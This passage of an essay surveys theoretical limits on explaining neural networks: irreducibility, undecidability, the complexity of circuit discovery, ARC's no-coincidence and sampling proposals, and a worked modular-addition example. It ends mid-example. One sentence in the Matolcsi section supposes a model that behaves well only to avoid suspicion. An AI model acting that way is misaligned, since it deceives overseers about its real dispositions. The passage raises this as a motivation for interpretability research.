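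The definition is also awkward to apply to language models. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers and produces one result, so there is no growing n. Irreducibility makes more sense as a claim about long outputs, where n is the number of tokens generated. It would then mean that nobody can reliably predict how a long answer will end without working through the text before it.

Such a model might still be understandable. Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that if the process leading from neurons to consciousness were irreducible, nobody could understand consciousness, because understanding something means being able to predict or at least anticipate its final state. That is a demanding standard. Even for Rule 30, one can prove from the rule alone that every row from the second onwards begins 110. The first cell of a new row is 0 xor (0 or 1), which is 1. The second is 0 xor (1 or something),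 which is also 1, and the third is 1 xor (1 or something), which is 0. We would therefore know something about infinitely many rows even if someone proved that there is no shortcut for computing whole rows.

### Wolfram's minimal models of machine learning

In his August 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram argues that training succeeds by finding irreducible processes that happen to do what is wanted. He replaced neural networks with much simpler systems whose workings he could draw. The main one is a "rule array", a grid in which each position uses one of two rules, and the choice of rule corresponds to a weight in a neural network.

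Wolfram trained these arrays by changing one randomly chosen position at a time and keeping any change that did not make the result worse. In one experiment, he sought a pattern that started from a single black cell and died out after exactly 50 steps. In another, the target was 30 steps, and training reached it after 1,705 attempted changes, 780 of which contributed to the final array. He also trained an array on a simple mathematical function using 50,000 attempted changes, and built a tiny transformer that learned to continue a sine wave.

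The successful arrays mostly looked messy. In the 50-step experiment, a person could get the right answer by placing one copy of the second rule in the correct position, but random changes usually led to something far more complicated. Different runs also found different solutions. The experiments show that a very simple kind of training can work without producing a mechanism that anyone recognises.

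The further claim that the arrays are irreducible is a conjecture. Wolfram writes that training ends up using "what we can expect to be computationally irreducible processes", and his evidence is mainly that the pictures look complicated and no explanation is apparent. Some of his arrays compute functions of three inputs, each 0 or 1, so a table listing the output for each of the eight possible combinations predicts everything the array will output, however complicated its insides are. We still lack an explanation of why these arrays work, and a proof about prediction would not show whether one exists.

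He also gives evidence that understandable solutions exist. Starting from a formula, he built an array for one of these functions whose workings can be followed, although it was considerably larger than the arrays that training found. This supports his view that making systems understandable involves a tradeoff, but not his stronger suggestion that systems required to be understandable could probably not match the successes of machine learning. It is also unclear whether large networks trained with gradients resemble small arrays trained by random changes.

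Wolfram allows one "important loophole". Every irreducible system, he says, contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that one can describe without following every step. A small example is the pattern 110 at the start of Rule 30's rows. He doubts that the pockets in a trained network will always concern anything we care about. His view is more pessimistic than the no-coincidence conjecture, which is roughly that sufficiently surprising behaviour always has a reason. Whether he is right about a particular network depends on what researchers find inside it.

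### Questions that no program can answer

Irreducibility only makes prediction slow. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the correct yes-or-no answer in every case, however long it runs. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H outputs that it doesn't. H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

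Rice's theorem, published by Henry Rice in 1953, extends this result to every property of what a program computes, except those that all programs have or all lack. Suppose we could test for such a property, and some program Q has it while a program that never stops on any input does not. (If the program that never stops has the property, we can test for the opposite property instead.) To find out whether a program p stops on input x, we could write a new program that first runs p on x and, if that stops, behaves like Q. The new program has the property exactly when p stops on x, so our test would solve the halting problem.

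Both theorems concern infinitely many cases, so they do not show that nobody could ever verify what a language model will do. A neural network with finite precision and a limit on input length is a finite function, so a program can answer any precisely stated question about its input-output behaviour by trying every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and room for 1,000 of them, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, inputs. Trying them all is possible in principle, for Laplace's demon for example, but not for any physical computer.

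Letting the model write for ever does not change this if it can only see its last 1,000 tokens. If it always chooses the most probable next token, the same 1,000 tokens always lead to the same continuation. There are only about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible sequences of that length, so the model must eventually stop or start repeating itself, and running it for long enough will show which. Undecidability can arise when the model can store and read back an unlimited amount, for example if it can consult everything it has ever written or use an external memory that keeps growing. No actual computer has unlimited memory, although it is often convenient to reason as if one had.

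### Undecidable properties in physics

Physicists have also found undecidable questions about idealised physical systems. In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces can act as a universal computer. Whether the particle ever reaches a certain region can then depend on whether some program stops. This unpredictability is stronger than that of the logistic map, which came from an imprecise starting value. The question about the particle remains undecidable even if its starting state is known exactly.

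In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved a similar result about the spectral gap, the difference between a quantum system's lowest energy and the next one up. They described a family of two-dimensional grids of quantum particles in which the presence of a gap, as the grid grows without limit, depends on whether a program stops. No general method can therefore use a description of how neighbouring particles interact to determine whether there will be a gap.

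In *More Really Is Different* (2009), Mile Gu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about magnets. They studied an infinite grid of atoms with a repeating pattern of interactions and proved that no general method can derive many of the grid's large-scale properties from those interactions. They regard the result as evidence that such systems have emergent behaviour. The title refers to Anderson's "More Is Different".

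All three results depend on something infinite. Moore's particle needs a position with unlimited precision, and the two grids have no edge. A computer could, in principle, calculate the energies of any finite grid exactly. But there is no general formula for how large a finite grid must be before it reliably shows how the infinite one behaves, since such a formula would let us settle the undecidable question by calculating a large enough finite grid. Someone who studies ever larger grids may therefore see the same behaviour across a very wide range of sizes before it changes.

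A particular language model is more like one finite grid, so we can't infer from these theorems that any question about it is undecidable. Answering the question may still take an enormous amount of computation.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much computation it takes to find explanations inside multi-layer perceptrons. These are networks built from successive layers of neurons, and they also occur as components of transformers. One of the paper's basic questions is whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given number of neurons that produces the same output by itself as the whole network does. They asked this both for a given input (the local version) and for every possible input (the global version).

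The obvious way to find a circuit is to try every subset of neurons, but a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, subsets. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The local version of the circuit question is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but every known method for finding one takes impractically long in the worst case. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists, although nobody has proved it.

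The global version is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means making sure that no input makes it differ from the network. Its class, Σ₂ᵖ, contains problems with this two-stage form: there must be a circuit such that, for every input, the outputs match. Adolfi and colleagues classified many other questions of this kind:

| What the researcher wants | For given inputs | For all inputs |
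|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that is enough to produce the output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that changes the output to that of another run when activity is copied into it | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A guarantee that removing a few neurons from a chosen set changes nothing | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
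| A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential | Polynomial time | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another | Polynomial time | Unknown |

NP-hard means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and coNP is the corresponding class for questions whose "no" answers are easy to check. The sufficient-circuit problem stays hard even for networks with few layers. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that its hard versions are hard to approximate in all five ways they considered, such as always coming within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit.

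The tractable questions are weaker. For example, removing neurons one at a time can identify a sufficient circuit and one neuron essential to it. The full network gives the right output, so if an empty network would not, some removal must be the first to make the output wrong. The circuit just before that removal is sufficient, and the removed neuron is essential to it, but the circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful. It is also practical to check whether a behaviour survives the removal of any subset of a chosen set of neurons if that set is small, since 20 neurons have only about a million subsets.

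This helps explain some experimental results. An automated method by Conmy and colleagues goes through a network's components one at a time and removes those that make little difference to the network's output. Adolfi and colleagues think this method is well suited to finding the easier kind of circuit but unlikely to find minimal circuits. They also suggest that the difference in difficulty between local and global questions partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the inputs researchers test but fails on others.

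Hardness results of this kind describe the worst case over all possible networks, including ones designed to be difficult. Trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. The local sufficient-circuit problem can also be translated into a standard logic problem that existing programs often handle well in practice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

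Even in the worst case, the difficulty is in finding the circuit, which may be small and easy to use once found. The demon could find it by trying every subset. These results are therefore a good reason to expect some searches to fail, but such a failure is not evidence that the network lacks a short explanation.

### The Complexity Gap Theorem

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) tries to show that short explanations must be imperfect. He treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to interpret. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), the length of the shortest program that computes g. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant.

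His Complexity Gap Theorem states that if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. The proof is by contradiction. If f and g agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be greater than K(g).

The theorem is true, but it follows almost immediately from the definition of K, since no program shorter than the shortest program for f can reproduce f exactly. The theorem also guarantees only that the shorter program differs from f on at least one input, which might be one in 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ and never occur in practice. Rao claims that no regulation can pursue unrestricted capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error all at once, but an error on one input in 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ would be negligible by almost any standard.

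The theorem compares the length of an explanation with K, the length of the model's shortest description, not with the size of the model as we find it. A network with a billion weights might only compute the exclusive or of its first two inputs. Its K would then be tiny, and a one-line explanation would be perfect. To apply the theorem to a real model, we would need to know that the model has no short description, which is what is in question. No program can calculate K in general, so we can't find this out by a standard procedure.

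Some of Rao's stronger claims do not hold as stated. For example, he says that any explanation simpler than the model must have some error on average. But a simpler explanation can have an average error of exactly zero if the model behaves simply on all the inputs that occur and erratically only on inputs that never do.

Another of Rao's theorems concerns functions that assign a random yes or no to each of 2ⁿ inputs. His proof shows that, for almost all of these functions, every explanation shorter than roughly 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits is wrong at least a quarter of the time. Rao claims the same for explanations of up to about 2ⁿ bits, but this is false. A program that stores 60% of the answers and guesses the more common answer for the rest needs only a little more than 0.6 × 2ⁿ bits and is wrong at most 20% of the time. A trained model, moreover, is not a random function. If the right answers to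 new questions were unrelated to those in the training data, training could not have helped the model answer them.

A description's length is also a poor guide to whether people can understand it. Rule 30 takes one line to write, but people struggle to understand its behaviour, while a railway timetable may fill a book and still be easy to use. Since Rao's explanations are functions, his theorem concerns only the model's outputs, not the steps that lead to them.

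In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) cites both Wolfram and Rao but draws a much stronger conclusion. He argues that if people could fully explain a language model, its behaviour would follow from a set of readable rules. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s in which engineers wrote specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Because expert systems are weaker than language models, he concludes that no such rules can exist.

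The argument wrongly generalises from the expert systems people managed to build to every possible set of rules. The history of the 1980s is evidence about what specialists could put into words and engineers could write down at the time, but we can infer little from it about rules someone might extract from a trained network with better tools.

### Facts that no finite reasoner can reach

In every case in this section, the mechanism determines the answer. Rule 30 determines each cell of its millionth row, and a network either contains a sufficient circuit of ten neurons or doesn't. Turing's proof also relies on D either stopping or running for ever. These limits are therefore epistemic, although they don't depend on human memory or intelligence. Zwirn and Delahaye remark that undecidability prevents us from predicting a fact about a fully deterministic machine.

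The halting problem is also a better candidate than Bohmian velocities for what Boge and Grünke call fundamental opacity. Any agent that works in finitely many steps will be unable to tell whether some programs halt, even if it knows every program in complete detail. The demon avoids this limit only if "arbitrarily fast" includes finishing infinitely many steps, for example by taking half a second for the first, a quarter for the second, and so on. It could then watch an endless run in full and see that the program never stops.

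Some people would still call such limits metaphysical, as Bedau did, because a process lacks a shortcut whether or not anybody tries to predict it. But lacking a shortcut doesn't make any part of the process undetermined.

A second reason comes from Chalmers's definition of strong emergence, which depends on what is deducible in principle. If a deduction must be a finite proof within some fixed system, some large-scale properties of Gu's infinite magnets would count as strongly emergent. They would not count on Wilson's account, since the theorem gives the magnets no new power to affect anything. Chalmers could also exclude them by allowing his ideal reasoner infinitely many steps, which seems closer to what "in principle" is supposed to mean.

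The most serious case for a metaphysical reading comes from philosophers who deny that a statement can be true if it cannot be proved. The mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer held that a mathematical statement is true only if someone can construct a proof of it, and Michael Dummett defended a similar view of truth more generally. On this view, if a program never stops but nobody could ever prove it, we are not entitled to say there is a fact about whether it stops. The limit would then be of type (d3), where there is no fact of the matter. Most mathematicians disagree, because at each step the program has either stopped or not, and this seems to settle whether it ever stops.

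Even Brouwer's view would not make a bounded language model's behaviour indeterminate. He accepted that a statement about a finite collection is either true or false if we have a method for checking each member, and the model's 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs are such a collection. Rejecting this conclusion would require strict finitism, which accepts only calculations that people could actually carry out. A strict finitist would have to say that there may be no fact about whether a model would ever produce a certain sentence, even though anyone can run the model on any input and get a definite answer.

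## Whether every surprising behaviour has an explanation

Undecidability and computational hardness can keep people from finding an explanation, but they do not settle whether a short one exists. A network's weights might determine its behaviour even though nothing shorter than the whole computation explains it. Some researchers doubt that this ever happens when the behaviour is surprising, while others think it happens in exactly the cases people care about.

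### Gowers's no-coincidence principle

Mathematicians are confident of many things they cannot prove, such as that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to explain neural networks, describes how the mathematician Timothy Gowers accounts for this confidence with his no-coincidence principle: when an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, the first million would contain about 110,000 threes, whereas a million random digits would contain about 100,000, give or take 300. Nobody sees any reason for such an excess, so it probably doesn't exist.

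The reason need not be a proof. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave 1. Up to 50, eight primes leave 3 and six leave 1. Mathematicians roughly understand why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) offers a possible counterexample. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Most mathematicians expect one to exist for every size divisible by four. A rough count makes this look surprising. There are 2²⁵⁶ grids of size 16, each with 120 pairs of rows, and two random rows agree in exactly half their places with probability 0.1964. If the pairs were independent, we would expect only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ Hadamard matrices of that size (2²⁵⁶ × 0.1964¹²⁰).

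Hadamard matrices exist at size 16 because four copies of any Hadamard matrix, arranged in a square with the signs reversed in one copy, make another of twice the size. But Matolcsi and his colleagues at ARC could find no simple argument that they exist at every multiple of four. He says that ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or has an explanation nobody has found. A defender of Gowers could say the same about any example, which makes the informal principle very hard to test.

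### A conjecture about reversible circuits

ARC's formal version concerns circuits, which pass a string of bits through a series of simple gates. A circuit is reversible if every gate is, so one can always work out the input from the output. A reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

When n is 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and 2²⁰ (about a million) inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such hits, and the chance of none at all would be

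(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits nevertheless have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten final zeros into ten ones. Luck cannot explain such circuits in general. When n is 20, the same estimate gives a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ that a random shuffle has the property, and there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits of the size and layout that ARC suggests. If they all behaved like random shuffles, we would expect none of them to have the property.

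The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a program V, the verifier, that reads a circuit C and a string π, the advice, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

1. For every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice is a hint about the circuit's structure. For the circuit that flips every bit, the advice might be that each of the last n bits passes through a single NOT gate. The verifier could confirm this from the wiring without running the circuit. The conjecture is only that suitable advice exists, not that anyone could find it.

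ARC first considered a simpler property, that a circuit always outputs 1. A verifier could test for that without an explanation, by running the circuit on a few inputs. This test doesn't work for P, because when n is 100, a typical circuit produces a hit on only about one in 10³⁰ of the relevant inputs, and a few runs would not distinguish it from one that never produces a hit.

### Why the verifier may make mistakes

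A single hit is enough to prove that a circuit lacks property P, but proving that a circuit has it requires ruling out every hit, which is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. To see why, suppose D is any circuit that takes n bits and outputs one. We can build a reversible circuit that copies three n-bit strings x, y and z to its output, but flips every bit of z whenever D(x) is 0. If z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) is 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when D never outputs 1.

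If the verifier could never accept a circuit that lacked the property, any advice it accepted would be a short proof that the circuit had the property. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever the "yes" answers to a problem have short proofs, so do the "no" answers. Most computer scientists think this is false. ARC's conjecture is much weaker, because the verifier may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits.

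Some mistakes would be unavoidable even with accurate advice. If a circuit with n = 10 leaves its first ten bits alone and scrambles the other twenty in no discernible pattern, only 1,024 cases matter among the inputs that end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit, so the chance of no hits is about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier must accept the circuits that happen to have no hits, and ARC thinks it will also have to accept similar circuits that do have hits, because their structure is the same. The advice explains how the chance of no hits rose from 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ to 37%, but whether a particular circuit then has no hits is luck.

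### What a refutation would mean

A trained network is similarly surprising because its loss is far lower than a random network's. The general belief behind Gowers's principle leads ARC to think that the trained network's structure explains the lower loss. ARC says that if the conjecture turned out to be false, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change research direction.

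A refutation of the conjecture might tell us little about trained networks. The first condition covers every circuit with property P, so the conjecture could fail because of circuits unlike any that training produces. ARC also admits that it may have formulated the conjecture badly. Even if the conjecture is true, the verifier might rely on advice that doesn't describe a circuit's structure in any natural way. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

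ARC's explanations also don't have to make sense to people. ARC thinks it is unsafe to assume that humans can understand the parts of a network that matter for safety. It hopes computers will use the explanations, for example to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic.

### From circuits to neural networks

To say whether a network's behaviour is surprising, one needs to know what networks do by chance. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs. The answer depends on the activation function σ, the nonlinear step that each unit applies. If two inputs produce values with correlation k at one layer, then at the next layer the correlation is

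C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / ⟨σ²⟩,

where the coefficients a₀, a₁ and so on depend on σ, and ⟨σ²⟩ is the average of σ² over a standard normal distribution. Since a₀ is the average of σ itself, two unrelated inputs stay unrelated only if that average is zero.

The exclusive-or network used the activation function max(0, z), which has an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For this function C(0) is 1/π, so two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one step, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. A deep random network of this kind therefore responds to all inputs in much the same way. Subtracting 0.40 from the function reverses the effect, so a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one step and 0.36 after two. These results rely on an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width.

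Dunbar and Aaronson suggest a new version of the no-coincidence conjecture for networks with zero-average activation functions. The rare property would be that no input in a chosen set makes every output negative. They do not claim to know whether this version is true. They argue that if the no-coincidence conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect some inside AI models. But training does not pick networks at random, so we would still have to check whether it tends to produce such circuits.

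### Competing with sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an account of the group's work in 2025, proposes a more practical standard, which is whether an explanation helps someone estimate a network's average output better than the usual method of running it on many random inputs. Understanding the network may make this possible. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. A catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random runs to see one. But someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their separate probabilities from about three million runs and multiply them.

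ARC's matching sampling principle is that understanding should never do worse than sampling. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every choice of weights θ an explanation π, such that

(G(θ, π, ε) − average of M)² ≤ ε² × variance of M,

where M is the network's output. The right-hand side is the squared error that one would expect from 1/ε² random runs, and G may take about as long as those runs would. G must also be "mechanistic", which ARC does not define formally. Roughly, G has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure. If the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that G tries, but the explanation gives no reason to expect this elsewhere and otherwise suggests an average of 0, G should answer 100/2ⁿ for a network with n-bit inputs. A sampler would answer 1.

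This first version has a loophole, because π could contain the average itself. In the version ARC defends, the network takes a second input, the context, and G has to do well on average over random contexts that π cannot depend on.

The principle allows for some facts that have no explanation. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, when a simple estimate predicts 50%. If its 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were like independent coin tosses, a difference this large would be practically impossible. But if only the first ten bits affect the output, there are just 1,024 cases, and chance typically moves the share by about 1.6 percentage points, so 49% is not unusual. The explanation should include the fact that only ten bits matter, and G can find the 49% by trying the 1,024 cases. ARC calls the 49% part of the circuit's "unexplainable randomness".

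The explanation may also be about as long as the network's weights. ARC claims that an explanation can spare us from running the network on enormous numbers of inputs, not that every network has an explanation shorter than itself. A trillion-word explanation would be useless to a human reader but still tiny compared with a list of everything a language model might output.

The principle is useful only if someone finds the explanation. ARC also has a version in which a second program builds the explanation while the network trains, in about the same amount of time.

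In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) met its standard for one class of networks, wide multi-layer perceptrons with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates the average output of such a network without running it. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate averages, variances and more complicated correlations for each layer in turn. For a single unit that outputs max(0, z), where z follows a standard normal distribution, calculus gives an average of about 0.40 without trying any values of z.

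On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of compute, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, but they often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised them for hardware. They could also estimate some probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error below 30%.

This is good evidence that one can sometimes work out a network's behaviour from its weights without running it. But the method depends on the weights being random. A random network has no learned abilities to explain, so the method needs no explanation π. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects that the next step, extending it to trained networks, will be much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* calls for work on trained models with fewer than 1,500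 parameters, because even models with a few hundred are not yet easy to understand fully.

### Why "Obama" follows "Barack"

Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left because he doubted its plans. He worried most about facts that a model picks up from its data. Given "Barack", GPT-2 (an early language model) continues with "Obama". The reason is a long story about American politics, and none of it is in the network. An explanation based on the weights would have to treat the pairing as a brute fact.

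But if some regularities need no explanation, someone has to decide which ones. A developer could treat good behaviour whenever a prompt asks for it as just another regularity in the data, but that would miss a model that behaves well only to avoid suspicion. The search for an explanation could also go too far. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both, a program looking for the best explanation might needlessly rediscover Newton's theory. Matolcsi reports that ARC's researchers usually gave their most ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, while he put it at about zero.

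A researcher who had returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi in 2026 that the group had since changed its view. ARC had once been willing to treat facts such as the value of a queen in chess as brute regularities, but it now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. If losing its queen makes a model 96.2% less likely to beat a certain opponent, ARC should be able to derive that figure from the two players' programs. Only facts about the outside world, such as which names occur together, may go unexplained, and ARC prefers these to be as simple as possible. This makes the programme easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a chess program by calling the result a brute fact. The researcher added that if someone picks a function at random, no explanation of its outputs is shorter than a list of them.

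### Truths with no shorter reason

Gregory Chaitin showed that mathematics contains facts like this. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a program written by tossing a coin for each bit eventually stops, if the language is one where no complete program is the beginning of another. Each program of L bits has probability 2^(−L), so Ω is the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs that stop.

Anyone who knew the first N binary digits of Ω could solve the halting problem for every program of up to N bits. They would run all programs side by side, adding 2^(−L) to a running total each time a program of L bits stopped, until the total reached the value given by those N digits. Any program of N bits or fewer that was still running would never stop, because its contribution would push the total above Ω. Therefore, no program much shorter than N bits can produce the first N digits. Mathematicians also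 cannot prove many more digits than their axioms have bits. To prove more, they would have to add assumptions that contain about as much information as the extra digits. Chaitin concluded that these digits are true for no reason simpler than themselves.

Ω refutes the broader idea that every mathematical truth follows from something simpler, but it does not refute Gowers. Its digits look like coin tosses, so it is no coincidence that a particular digit is 1.

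Ω has infinitely many digits, but a finite network can show something similar. Suppose someone trains a network to memorise a million pictures, each labelled 0 or 1 by a coin toss. In any given language, fewer than one in a thousand such lists of labels has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list itself. So there is almost certainly no short answer to why these pictures get a 1 and those get a 0. Researchers might still explain how the network stores the labels and how training put them there.

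A behaviour can therefore be fixed by a network's weights and have no short explanation. This is a limit of type (c), the lack of a shortcut, and more intelligence would not help. The demon could list every answer, but it could not make the list much shorter. Language models presumably contain many arbitrary facts of this kind. They can't consist only of such facts, though, because models trained on randomised data may memorise it but never learn to generalise, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out. The disagreement is about how much of what a model does well has a short explanation, and whether people could understand it.

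### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism adds a requirement that ARC leaves out, which is that people can understand the explanation. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence if its knowledge falls within a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of it. People may take as long as they need and use good explanations, memory devices and other aids.

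| Claim | What has an explanation | Permitted length | Must people understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational no-coincidence conjecture | Every reversible circuit with property P | Polynomial in the circuit's size | No |
| Matching sampling principle | The average outputs of any network | About the size of the network | No |
| Explanatory Optimism | All or most of what matters in an intelligence's behaviour | Whatever people can manage with time and aids | Yes |

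Either idea could be true without the other. Every surprising circuit might have an explanation that only a machine could use. Or people might be able to understand every network that training produces, even though some artificial circuits have no explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak form, because it is unclear how the research could proceed if most of a model's concepts were alien to people. They are right if the goal is for people to understand the model as a whole. More limited projects could still succeed, such as finding the component that causes a particular error. ARC's programme could also continue, since it never relied on human understanding. The weak form might not be enough for someone worried about safety, because the part nobody understands could be the part that causes harm.

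Ayonrinde and Jaburi also support the principle with an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Any universal computer can run any other computer's programs, if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps minds above a certain level can similarly understand whatever any comparable mind understands. They leave it to others to define the levels and prove the claim.

The analogy doesn't establish that understanding is universal, which the principle requires. A patient person with pencil and paper can carry out any forward pass, and in that sense people are universal computers. But the case of the demon showed that doing the arithmetic isn't the same as understanding it.

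### The argument from expert systems

Cheng holds almost the opposite view, that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones nobody can explain. He argues mainly from the weakness of expert systems, and so assumes that readable rules covering everything a model does would be no better than the rules engineers wrote in the 1980s.

Cheng does not say how long the rules may be, and his argument fails either way. If they can be any length, the arithmetic of a forward pass, written out with all the weights, is already a suitable set. Anyone can read each step, such as "multiply this number by that one", and together the steps do everything the model does, so they are not weaker than it. If the rules have to be short enough for a person to grasp, Cheng needs evidence that no short set could match a language model, and neither the history of expert systems nor Rao's Complexity Gap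 Theorem provides it.

Cheng also argues that length is not the only obstacle. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* who cuts up an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how far the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment ago, and so on. Cheng first allows that a thick enough manual could describe all this in theory, though not in practice. Later he says such a description is impossible even in principle, because language and rules are discrete while the butcher's skill is continuous and all its variables depend on one another.

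But people often describe continuous, interdependent things in a few symbols. Newton's law of gravitation describes in one line how every planet continuously pulls on every other. Cheng counts mathematical formulas as discrete too, so he can't dismiss this example. He is also mistaken that a language model's billions of parameters influence one another simultaneously, with no clear causal chain. In a forward pass the weights don't change, and each layer's numbers depend only on numbers calculated before them. Computers also store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so even the model's internal states are discrete.

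Cheng considers whether a model could explain itself and rejects the idea, arguing that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a complex system from fully describing itself. The theorem is that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove every arithmetical truth. It does not rule out complete self-description, and programmers have often written programs that print their own source code.

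Cheng's conclusion would not follow even if no readable set of rules covered everything a model can do. A set of rules might leave out only a few trivial abilities and still explain the valuable ones. Explaining a skill also does not require listing what to do in every situation.

So Cheng has not shown that the valuable abilities lack an explanation, or even that they lack a short one. To show that they lack a short one, he would need an ability whose shortest accurate description is nearly as long as the part of the network that produces it. No general procedure can find the shortest description of a program, so he would have to prove this for that particular ability. Refuting him is easier, because one short, accurate explanation of a valuable ability would be enough.

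## Networks and machine concepts that have been explained

The networks that researchers understand best perform tasks too simple to raise Cheng's concern, such as adding two numbers. But nobody could explain these networks either when their training ended, so if someone can now, the earlier failure was epistemic. If people can learn the concepts a strong chess program uses, the earlier failure to explain those concepts was epistemic too.

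### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This is modular addition, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The network had one layer, with 512 units in its MLP. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

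They found that the network places each number on a circle. If there are p numbers, the number a gets the angle 2πka/p, where the frequency k is how many times the numbers 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle. For an example small enough to work through by hand, take p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1, and let A, B and C be the angles of a, b and a possible answer c.

1. The first weights turn each number into a cosine and a sine. For 5 these are −0.22 and −0.97, and for 4 they are −0.90 and −0.43.
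2. The attention and MLP steps combine them into the cosine and sine of A + B. The cosine is cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22. The sine is sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.97.
3. The last weights give every possible answer c the score cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C, which equals cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).
4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies and favours the answer with the highest total.

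The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of p. Here a + b is 9, so the winner is c = 2:

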